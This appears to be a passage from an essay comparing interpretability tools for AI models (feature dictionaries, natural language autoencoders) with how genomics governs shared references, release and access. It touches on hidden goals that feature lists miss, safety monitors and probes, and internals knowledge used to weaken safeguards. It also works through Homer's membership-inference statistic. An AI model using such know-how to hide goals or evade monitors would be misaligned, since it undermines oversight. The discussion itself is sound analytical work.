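A dictionary can change with its training data even if the model stays the same. In *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Ihor Kendiukhov studied Geneformer, a network that learned from the gene activity of about 30 million cells. He switched off one feature at a time and recorded which later features changed. He called a link between two features coherent if they shared a biological annotation. He then fed the network the same cells with two different dictionaries. The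 share of coherent links was 52.9 percent with a dictionary trained on one line of leukaemia cells, and 68.8 percent with a dictionary trained on that line and several tissues.

Kendiukhov then kept the dictionary trained on several tissues but gave the network immune, kidney and lung cells. The share hardly changed, at 68.5 percent. He concludes that coherence depends on the dictionary, not the cells, but the 16-point difference may also have other causes. The first analysis used dictionaries for all 18 layers and started from 120 features, while the second used four layers and 90 features. In scGPT, another network for single cells, a dictionary trained on several tissues reached only 53 percent, so training on varied data doesn't guarantee a high share.

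Features also changed from layer to layer. In a companion study, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) found that only 2 to 3 percent of Geneformer's features had a match in the next layer. Separate training runs could explain some of this mismatch, but probably not most of it, since Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries for a single layer shared far more of their features.

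Feature labels carried over between the two networks much better than individual features could. Kendiukhov labelled features with terms from public gene databases and found 1,142 pairs of biological processes that were linked in both Geneformer and scGPT, about ten times as many as expected by chance. The comparison was possible because biologists already had a shared vocabulary for genes. Researchers have no equally well-tested list of concepts for language models, so they have to compare features using labels that are often wrong.

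Agreement between networks can also be misleading. Kendiukhov checked the links against experiments in which scientists suppressed individual genes in real cells. The links correctly predicted the direction of change in another gene's activity 56.4 percent of the time, only slightly better than guessing. Both networks seem to have learned which genes are active together, but little about which genes control others.

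### Testing descriptions in words

Natural language autoencoders replace numbered features with descriptions in words, but a good reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a description can identify an activation and still be wrong about it. The nickname "Tiny" can likewise identify a very tall man to his friends. Yet according to *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), the reconstruction score is the main criterion users of these tools apply.

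In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave another language model the descriptions from Anthropic's four public autoencoders, without the original text. The model picked the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96 percent of the time, and it answered questions about properties such as topic or tense with 79 to 86 percent accuracy. But over three-quarters of the claims in the descriptions were unsupported by the text or contradicted it.

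One passage gave Di'Jonn Grizzell as the real name behind a stage name. The description correctly indicated that the passage gave a person's real name, but offered "Kristopher Ellis" and two other invented names. Invented details like these may explain how descriptions can be both so useful and so inaccurate. To calculate the error rate, Lek and colleagues checked claims only against the text, so a true statement about the model's own reasoning could count as unsupported.

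When Lek and colleagues trained new autoencoders, the descriptions became more informative and less accurate as reconstruction improved. Part of the reason is that the best possible reconstruction depends only on the average of the activations that fit a description. Suppose an activation points up, down, left or right with equal probability. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down, but the average of left and right is zero, the same as the average of all four, so training does not reward the description. Lek and colleagues changed the task so that the second network had to clean up a noisy copy of the activation using the description. "Horizontal" is then useful because it rules out directions that the noisy copy alone does not rule out. The new method kept much of the gain in information and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

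Rebuilding is a problem for feature dictionaries too. Lek and colleagues cite work by Zhang and Turner in which autoencoders with different starting points reconstructed activations about equally well but differed in how plausible their descriptions were.

The descriptions can still reveal things that are hard to learn by asking the model. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blog author's age, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. They tried 32 wordings of each question, and for almost every one, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text. But this test works only for a model that has knowledge it can't easily report. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 could answer far more accurately from the text, so the test would reveal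 little about it.

Bazzani and Mossing also made the descriptions more accurate by giving the autoencoder activations from many layers and from earlier words, and by briefly rewarding it for true claims at the end of training. Rewarding true claims throughout training made the descriptions vague. All the test scores they tracked rose early in training, but the scores for identifying a book's period and for revealing how the model solved maths problems later fell, while reconstruction continued to improve. A new version with a better reconstruction score may therefore be worse for some uses.

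### Which uses need a stable reference

A dictionary can provide coordinates even if a second laboratory couldn't train an identical one. If everyone who studies a model downloads the same file, feature 6510 means the same thing to all of them, just as everyone can use the reference genome GRCh38 although most of it comes from one man. Researchers who want to reuse labels, compare experiments on one model or check a published finding need a fixed file with a version number.

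Claims about the model itself need much more support. If a researcher says that a model has a certain number of concepts, or that "starts with S" is one of its basic units, the finding should hold across seeds and dictionary sizes. The evidence on rebuilding, splitting and absorption is strong enough to reject such claims when they rest on a single dictionary. Researchers take an even greater risk when they conclude that a model has no concept of something because the dictionary has no feature for it. That conclusion requires good coverage of rare concepts, where dictionaries are weakest, so a company can't rule out a hidden goal in a model by searching a feature list.

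Tracking a model across versions requires a dictionary that still works on the new version, and there is little evidence that dictionaries do. The safest approach is probably to fine-tune the old dictionary, then retest any feature that matters.

Many other uses need only a tool that is right often enough to be worth checking. An investigator who wants to know why a model misbehaved can use a feature or a description to form a hypothesis, then test it by changing the prompt or the activation. Little harm is done if another seed would have suggested a different hypothesis first. Similarly, someone searching a dataset for accidental patterns can confirm them by looking at the data. A monitor for a known danger doesn't need a stable reference either, but it has to catch nearly every case, so a linear probe is usually a better choice if labelled examples exist.

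Labs could make it easier to tell these uses apart. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, recommends that researchers report how stable their features are across seeds and describe a dictionary as one of several valid ways to divide up the activations. It also recommends testing whether removing a feature removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the expected behaviour, and whether the feature affects anything else. Before a release, a lab could train a few extra dictionaries and add to each feature's label the chance that the feature reappears in a new one. This would take more computing, but users could then see which features they might reasonably build on and which may exist only in the released dictionary.

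## Rules and agreements: who controls a reference

Whether a field can rely on a reference also depends on who may publish, correct, use and withdraw it. Biologists have written rules for much of this, but laboratories often acted differently, so the rules alone don't show how references were controlled in practice.

### When to release

In February 1996 about 50 scientists and administrators from the Human Genome Project met in Bermuda at the invitation of the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. They agreed that large sequencing centres should post new human sequence online, preferably every day, a rule now usually described as release within 24 hours. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) reconstructs the more specific terms from transcripts, notes and interviews. A centre was to automatically post any unfinished stretch longer than 1,000 letters (raised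 to 2,000 in 1997) on its own website. It was to send finished sequence to the public databases immediately, and in 1997 the project defined "finished" as no more than one error in 10,000 letters.

John Sulston of the Sanger Centre in England and Robert Waterston of Washington University in St. Louis proposed daily release. They had led the mapping of the worm *C. elegans*, where laboratories shared results before publication to avoid repeating one another's work. The human genome centres also had to coordinate, so they claimed regions on a shared website. From 1997, a centre could claim only about three times as much sequence as it had released in the previous year. Daily release also made it harder to patent genes of unknown function, because a published sequence is no longer new.

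Maynard Olson, who led one of the laboratories, boycotted the meeting. He thought that a laboratory needed more than a day to find out whether a machine was running properly, and that the project had turned a technical question into a moral one. Craig Venter, who had not yet founded Celera, and his colleague Mark Adams did not object to centres releasing data daily if they wanted to, but opposed requiring every laboratory to do so. Sulston replied that the daily version was only a preview, which users could ignore.

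In practice, few centres released data daily, especially before 1998, and in 1997 some did so only every three months. Maxson Jones and colleagues call the rule partly aspirational. Even so, it was much stricter than the alternatives:

| Rule | Time before public release |
|---|---|
| US government agencies, from 1992 | Up to 6 months |
| Bermuda, from 1996 | Preferably a day for unfinished sequence |
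| Germany, until the 1998 Bermuda meeting | Up to 6 months of secrecy, then 3 months for selected companies |
| Japan, finished sequence in 1998 | Up to 3 months to report, then about 3 months of review |
| Celera | Promised every 3 months, but never did so |

The Bermuda rule spread because its supporters controlled most of the funding. The Wellcome Trust and the NIH together funded 90 percent of the human sequencing, and both made rapid release a condition of their grants. In March 1997 two US officials, Francis Collins and Aristides Patrinos, wrote to the German research ministry that a programme with Germany's restrictions was not really part of the project. Within a year the ministry had lifted the restrictions for its sequencing groups. It later said it could not trace any patent to the companies' period of early access. Japan received a similar letter in 1998, though without an explicit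 threat of exclusion.

The rule put these countries at a greater disadvantage than the United States. An American inventor could still apply for a patent up to a year after publishing a sequence, while many other countries had no such grace period. Collins and Patrinos were right that delays in one country could lead another to sequence the same DNA again. But although the rule was supposedly endorsed unanimously, two funders could have enforced it against nearly anyone.

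Early release created a further problem, because someone else could download a laboratory's data and publish the main findings first. About 40 scientists, editors and funders discussed this at another Wellcome Trust meeting, in Fort Lauderdale, Florida, in January 2003. Wellcome Trust's *Sharing Data from Large-scale Biological Research Projects* (2003) sets out their agreement. It covers "community resource projects", which exist mainly to make something for others to use, and divides the responsibility among three groups:

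- Funders require immediate release, and pay for upkeep and for the producers' own first analyses.
- Producers release their data without restrictions. At the start of a project they publish a description of what they will make and which analyses they plan.
- Users cite the producers and respect their interest in publishing a first account of the data.

The agreement does not give producers an enforceable right to publish first. The participants concluded that guaranteeing this right would require restricting the data, which would defeat the purpose. They asked producers to accept occasional breaches of etiquette as "a necessary risk". This is reasonable for a large centre with secure funding, but riskier for a junior scientist whose next job depends on one paper.

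An AI company chooses its own release date, usually to coincide with a paper or announcement. Anthropic, for example, released its natural language autoencoders with the research that introduced them. No outside funder can demand earlier release, because the company pays for the work itself. Daily release would also help little, since hardly anyone needs a half-trained dictionary.

The project description is more useful. Suppose a university group spends months training dictionaries for a 40-layer model, and the model's developer then releases its own complete set. If the developer had announced its plans, the group could have chosen another model. To discourage empty promises, other researchers could treat an announcement as a claim in the Bermuda sense, giving it weight only in proportion to what the developer has already delivered. The developer could also list the analyses it wants to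 publish first and leave everything else open from the start.

At the 1997 meeting, centres also agreed to exchange raw data and reassemble one another's sequence to look for errors. Two AI labs could similarly exchange activations from an open-weight model, each train a dictionary on the other's data, and publish the features that both found.

### Who may revise

The finished human genome still had gaps and errors, so its makers conceived the Genome Reference Consortium to look after it once the project ended, according to *Genome Reference Consortium* (2013), a handbook chapter from the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI). The consortium had four members: NCBI, Washington University's Genome Institute, the Sanger Institute and the European Bioinformatics Institute. Krol (2014) notes in *The Hunt for a New Human Reference Genome* that all four had been key participants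 in the original project. The consortium later took on the mouse and zebrafish genomes, and NCBI's *GRC* (2016) lists a zebrafish database as a fifth member.

Users can't vote on changes, but anyone can report a suspected error through the consortium's website. The main genome browsers mark the regions under review, so geneticists can see that a region is doubtful before anyone corrects it. Curators follow written procedures and record every change. They must also check out a file before editing it, which prevents two people from altering it at once.

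The version number shows what kind of change the consortium has made. A major release, such as build 38, renumbers positions on the chromosomes. A minor release only adds patches. The Genome Reference Consortium's *Introduction to Patches* describes two types. A fix patch corrects an error. For example, build 38 joins parts of two versions of the gene for ABO blood groups into a combination that nobody has observed in a person, and a fix patch supplies a real version. A novel patch adds an alternative sequence that some people have, without implying that the existing one is wrong.

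Curators were meant to merge fix patches into the chromosomes at the next major release. But the Genome Reference Consortium's *Putting sequences into a chromosome context* announces that the consortium has postponed build 39 indefinitely while it evaluates newer models such as the pangenome. The faulty sequence therefore remains in the chromosomes, and the correction is in a separate file that many laboratories leave out. The consortium also promises patches at regular intervals and describes a quarterly review, yet the latest patches Folland and colleagues could list in 2026 dated from 2022. Shared control has protected the coordinates from sudden changes without keeping the sequence up to date.

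A company can revise a feature dictionary in an afternoon or stop updating it. Google DeepMind's team did not need anyone's agreement to give less priority to research on sparse autoencoders. Its files remain usable, and under a permissive licence anyone can publish a corrected copy. But two outsiders may relabel the same feature differently, and nobody has the authority to decide which version other researchers should cite.

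Labs could adopt the consortium's distinction between major and minor releases. Suppose version 2.0 of a dictionary labels feature 6510 "starts with S", and someone shows that the feature misses the word "short". The lab corrects the label and calls the result version 2.1. Every feature keeps its number, so the numbers cited in earlier papers still refer to the same features. If the lab retrains the dictionary, the numbers no longer refer to the same directions. The lab should then call it version 3.0 and publish a table that matches old features to new ones where a match exists.

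Someone other than the maker of a dictionary can maintain its labels. The Genome Reference Consortium maintains the sequence and leaves the annotation of genes to others. A lab could likewise keep its dictionary file fixed while a university group, or a website such as Neuronpedia, collects error reports and revises the labels. The lab could also name a successor in advance to take over the version numbers and the list of known errors if the lab lost interest. Arranging this would take little effort at the time of release, but would be much harder after the team had moved to other work.

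### Who pays for upkeep

Government money supports most of the human reference. *$14 million supports work to diversify human genome research* (Strait, 2025) reports two grants totalling $29 million for the second phase of the pangenome. The grants come from the National Human Genome Research Institute, part of the NIH. According to *Director's Update* (Hutter, 2026), the institute has $663.2 million for 2026, and the president has proposed $620 million for 2027, a cut of about 6.5 percent.

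Such support can end quickly. FlyBase, the main database of fruit fly genes, relied on curators in Cambridge, England, whom the NIH paid through a grant to a foreign partner. The NIH abruptly ended payments of this kind. The curators now ask laboratories to contribute $250 a year for each person who works on flies. They warn that without enough contributions, the database will no longer be updated and will become steadily less useful. Each laboratory has a reason to let others pay, because the database is just as useful to those that contribute nothing.

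Stewards also have difficulty proving that people use their work. Dorantes-Gilardi, Ivey and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the impact of biobanks and cohort studies*, examined this for biobanks, which store biological samples or data along with information about the people they came from. For each of 500 biobanks, the researchers identified the papers that a user would be expected to cite. On average, about 41 percent of the articles that mentioned a biobank cited none of its papers. The figure was also 41 percent for UK Biobank, one of the best known, and 77 percent for GTEx, a collection of data on gene activity in human tissues.

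These figures are approximate. The researchers searched only titles, abstracts and acknowledgements, so they missed users who named a biobank only in the main text. Some of the articles they counted may also have mentioned a biobank without using it. But the gap is large enough that a funder who judged a biobank by its citations would probably undervalue it.

Biobank teams often get credit as co-authors instead. On average, about 60 percent of the articles that mentioned a biobank had at least one member of its team as an author. Dorantes-Gilardi and colleagues think that outsiders often offer co-authorship to avoid a long application for access. Co-authorship rewards the people who maintain a biobank, but it also gives them influence over who can use the data and perhaps over what gets published. For the biobanks with the highest impact, 44 percent of articles had a team member as an author,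 compared with 67 percent for those with the lowest.

In a statistical model of 468 biobanks, openness to outside researchers had the strongest significant association with impact, while collection size had no significant association. The model can't show that openness caused the impact, because a biobank with excellent data may attract both users and the money to serve them.

AI companies currently pay for most large dictionaries, so upkeep depends on whether the work still fits their plans. A company that wants its release to last could set aside money for several years of corrections when it publishes the files. It could also publish a short, citable description of each dictionary and ask users to give the version number. Citations would help a later steward show a funder that people still need the files. Download counts are less reliable evidence, since those for the natural language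 autoencoders changed severalfold within a month. The biobank figures suggest that a request will not be enough, so journals and conferences could require the version number, as many already require researchers to state where their data came from.

### Who may use it

Some data can harm the people it describes, even after researchers have combined it into group statistics. Until 2008 the NIH published summary results from many genetic studies of disease. A table might show that 32 percent of the chromosome copies in a group of patients had a certain DNA letter at a particular position. The tables didn't list anyone's DNA, and most geneticists considered them anonymous.

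In August 2008, Nils Homer and colleagues showed that they were not. Their method requires a DNA profile of the person in question. At each position it calculates

D = |Y − P| − |Y − M|

where Y is the frequency of a letter in the person's own DNA (0, 0.5 or 1), P is its frequency in a comparable population and M is its frequency in the study. D is positive if the person is closer to the study group than to the population.

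Suppose a person has two copies of a letter (Y = 1) that makes up 30 percent of copies in the population. If the study has 1,000 participants, including this person, and the others match the population exactly, then the letter's frequency in the study is M = 0.999 × 0.3 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.3007, and D = 0.7 − 0.6993 = 0.0007. Chance differences between the study and the population would typically be about 15 times as large, so we can learn almost nothing from one position. But averaging over 100,000 independent positions shrinks the chance differences about 300-fold, while the participant's effect on the frequencies remains. Someone with a person's DNA profile could therefore work out whether that person had been in the group with the disease.

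The NIH promptly removed the summary tables from public view and required researchers to apply for them. Ten years later, in November 2018, it made the results of most studies public again because it had decided that the benefits generally outweighed the risk. Institutions could still ask it to restrict studies of sensitive conditions or vulnerable groups. The original decision was still defensible, because nobody knew in 2008 how often people would misuse the method, and the NIH could restore access later but could not undo a disclosure. Nor could it recall copies of the tables that people had already downloaded.

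GISAID, a database of virus sequences, has set conditions on the use of its data since it opened in 2008. Indonesia had stopped sharing bird flu samples because it expected foreign companies to turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. GISAID offered laboratories more control over their data than a public database did. Users must identify themselves, credit the laboratories that supplied the data and make an effort to collaborate with them. They may share the data only with people who have accepted the same terms.

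During the Covid-19 pandemic, laboratories used GISAID to share millions of virus genomes, many of which they might not have put in an unrestricted database. But GISAID's ban on redistributing data made it hard for researchers to publish everything others needed to check their results. In early 2021, hundreds of scientists signed an open letter urging laboratories to put their sequences in unrestricted databases as well.

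A dispute in March 2023 exposed another weakness. Chinese scientists had uploaded genetic data to GISAID from the market in Wuhan where many of the first known patients had worked or shopped. Researchers from several other countries downloaded it and found genetic material from raccoon dogs in samples that had tested positive for the virus. GISAID then took the data down at the Chinese scientists' request, but the other researchers still had their copies. GISAID accused them of breaking its terms by publishing an analysis before the Chinese scientists did, and temporarily suspended their access. The researchers denied the accusation.

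The Fort Lauderdale participants had left the first-publication problem to etiquette, but GISAID addressed it with an enforceable condition. This probably persuaded more laboratories to share, but it also meant that one organisation both controlled the data and judged complaints about its use. That is a serious drawback when the data concern a politically sensitive question, because researchers who fear losing access have a reason to avoid the question.

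Most AI releases are closer to the Bermuda model. Anthropic's code for the Jacobian lens, for instance, is released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which the owner can't normally revoke. A company with a stricter licence might win a lawsuit against someone who broke it, but could not recover every copy of the files.

Labs should therefore look for harm before release. A dictionary can raise privacy problems because websites usually show the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and these may contain personal information. Computer scientists have also used the idea behind Homer's test to check whether a particular record was in a network's training data. A lab could publish the dictionary, filter the example texts, and make sensitive examples available on application. If it restricts access, it should state in advance its grounds for suspending users, and let someone outside the company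 hear appeals.

### Who is represented

Build 38 comes almost entirely from donors in the United States. A scientist at a sequencing company told Krol that Japanese customers had said the reference was great but did not really apply to the genomes they were interested in. The pangenome project set out to change this. Strait reports that its first phase has 350 people and its second will add 200. NHGRI says the project will select those 200 based on how likely their genomes are to add new variation.

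The project also includes a team that works on ethical, legal and social questions, such as consent, data protection and fair access. The original genome project had already reserved 3 percent of its budget, and later 5 percent, for such questions. Yet it discovered in 1996 that some of its DNA came from people who had not given proper consent, and it later took a far larger share of the sequence from the donor RP11 than his consent form had led him to expect. A team inside the project is better placed to notice such problems before sequencing begins. But it can prevent them only if the project's leaders have to take its advice, and a team that depends on the project for its budget may find it hard to insist.

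Representation can mean that a group's DNA is in the reference, or that members of the group help decide how others use it. A computer program that looks for new variation can achieve only the first. The Bermuda meeting had a similar limitation. The people who reported on their laboratories' plans there were mostly white men, all from rich countries, and the British and American participants had the most influence over the outcome. The rule they agreed on let scientists everywhere use the sequence for free, but most of those scientists had no part in making the rule.

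As far as anyone knows, AI models don't need the kind of protection that donors do, but the choice of which models to study still affects people. Most published dictionaries and lenses describe models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, so outsiders can examine those developers' products more closely than others. If researchers find a flaw in one family, it may only be because they had better tools for studying it. The choice of training text can also affect users. A dictionary that a lab trained mostly on English text may have few features for concepts that matter in Swahili, even if the model handles Swahili well, and a safety monitor based on that dictionary could then fail Swahili speakers more often.

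Each lab now selects models for its own reasons, which it need not publish. A shared steward would need a written rule. It could follow the pangenome's example and choose the model that differs most from those already covered, for example in its design or the languages of its training data. Or it could choose the model with the most users. The first rule would be better for learning whether findings hold for networks in general, and the second for protecting the public. A steward with a limited budget might alternate between them. Either rule would improve on always choosing the developer's own latest open-weight model, which is easiest for a company but from which outsiders learn the least about its competitors.

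### Whether frontier labs should release everything

A full release for a frontier lab's best model would include the model's parameters, a complete set of dictionaries and labels, and the code to use them. No lab has published all of this for its strongest closed model.

The best argument for a full release is that outsiders could check what companies say about their own products. If a company reports that it found no sign of deception inside a model, other researchers currently have to take its word for much of the evidence. With a full release, they could look for counterexamples, train their own dictionaries and test whether the labels are right. It would probably also lead to more research, as easier access did for engineered mice and for Celera's genes.

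Supporters of the Bermuda rule also argued that large centres should not have a privileged position in exploiting the genome. The same concern applies to AI, because a company that alone can see inside its model has an advantage over competitors and over independent researchers who want to study the model's risks. Eric Lander, a supporter who led one of the largest centres, thought that scientists who received the most public money had a strong obligation to serve everyone else. That argument does not apply to frontier labs, which mostly spend private money. A government that wanted similar openness from them would have to pass a law or attach conditions to something they need, such as public contracts.

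Companies have a strong commercial reason to refuse. A dictionary is of little use without the model's parameters, and those parameters are the product. Anyone who had them could offer the same service without paying for the training. A dictionary alone could give competitors clues about a model's size or training data. If every company had to give its best model away, some would probably invest less in the next one.

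Safety is the other main objection, since people can use knowledge of a model's internals to weaken its safeguards. The risk depends on what is already public. Releasing a dictionary for an open-weight model adds comparatively little risk beyond that of releasing the parameters. Fully releasing a closed model would leave the company unable to monitor use, refuse requests or correct a mistake. The NIH could at least stop new downloads of its tables in 2008. Harm from the copies already downloaded was limited to the people in the studies, whereas a copied frontier model could harm people who had nothing to do with it.

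Companies have an incentive to present concern for trade secrets as concern about misuse. To separate the two objections, we can ask whether a company would give access to people who neither compete with it nor intend harm. A government institute or an independent auditor could examine the model on the company's own computers, under an agreement that protects its secrets. If a company refuses even this, it needs a better reason than misuse. A company that grants access might still choose friendly auditors or forbid them to publish, so the agreement should let auditors publish their conclusions without the company's approval, after a short delay to remove secrets and dangerous details.

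The case for releasing complete dictionaries, training code and known errors is strong for open-weight models, because their weights are already public and cannot be recalled. For the strongest closed models, supervised access is the better choice for now. A lab could commit to reviewing that choice when it retires a model, since the model's secrets will have lost commercial value and other models of similar ability may already be public. But it should not promise release by a fixed date, because an old model can still be dangerous and a release cannot be undone.
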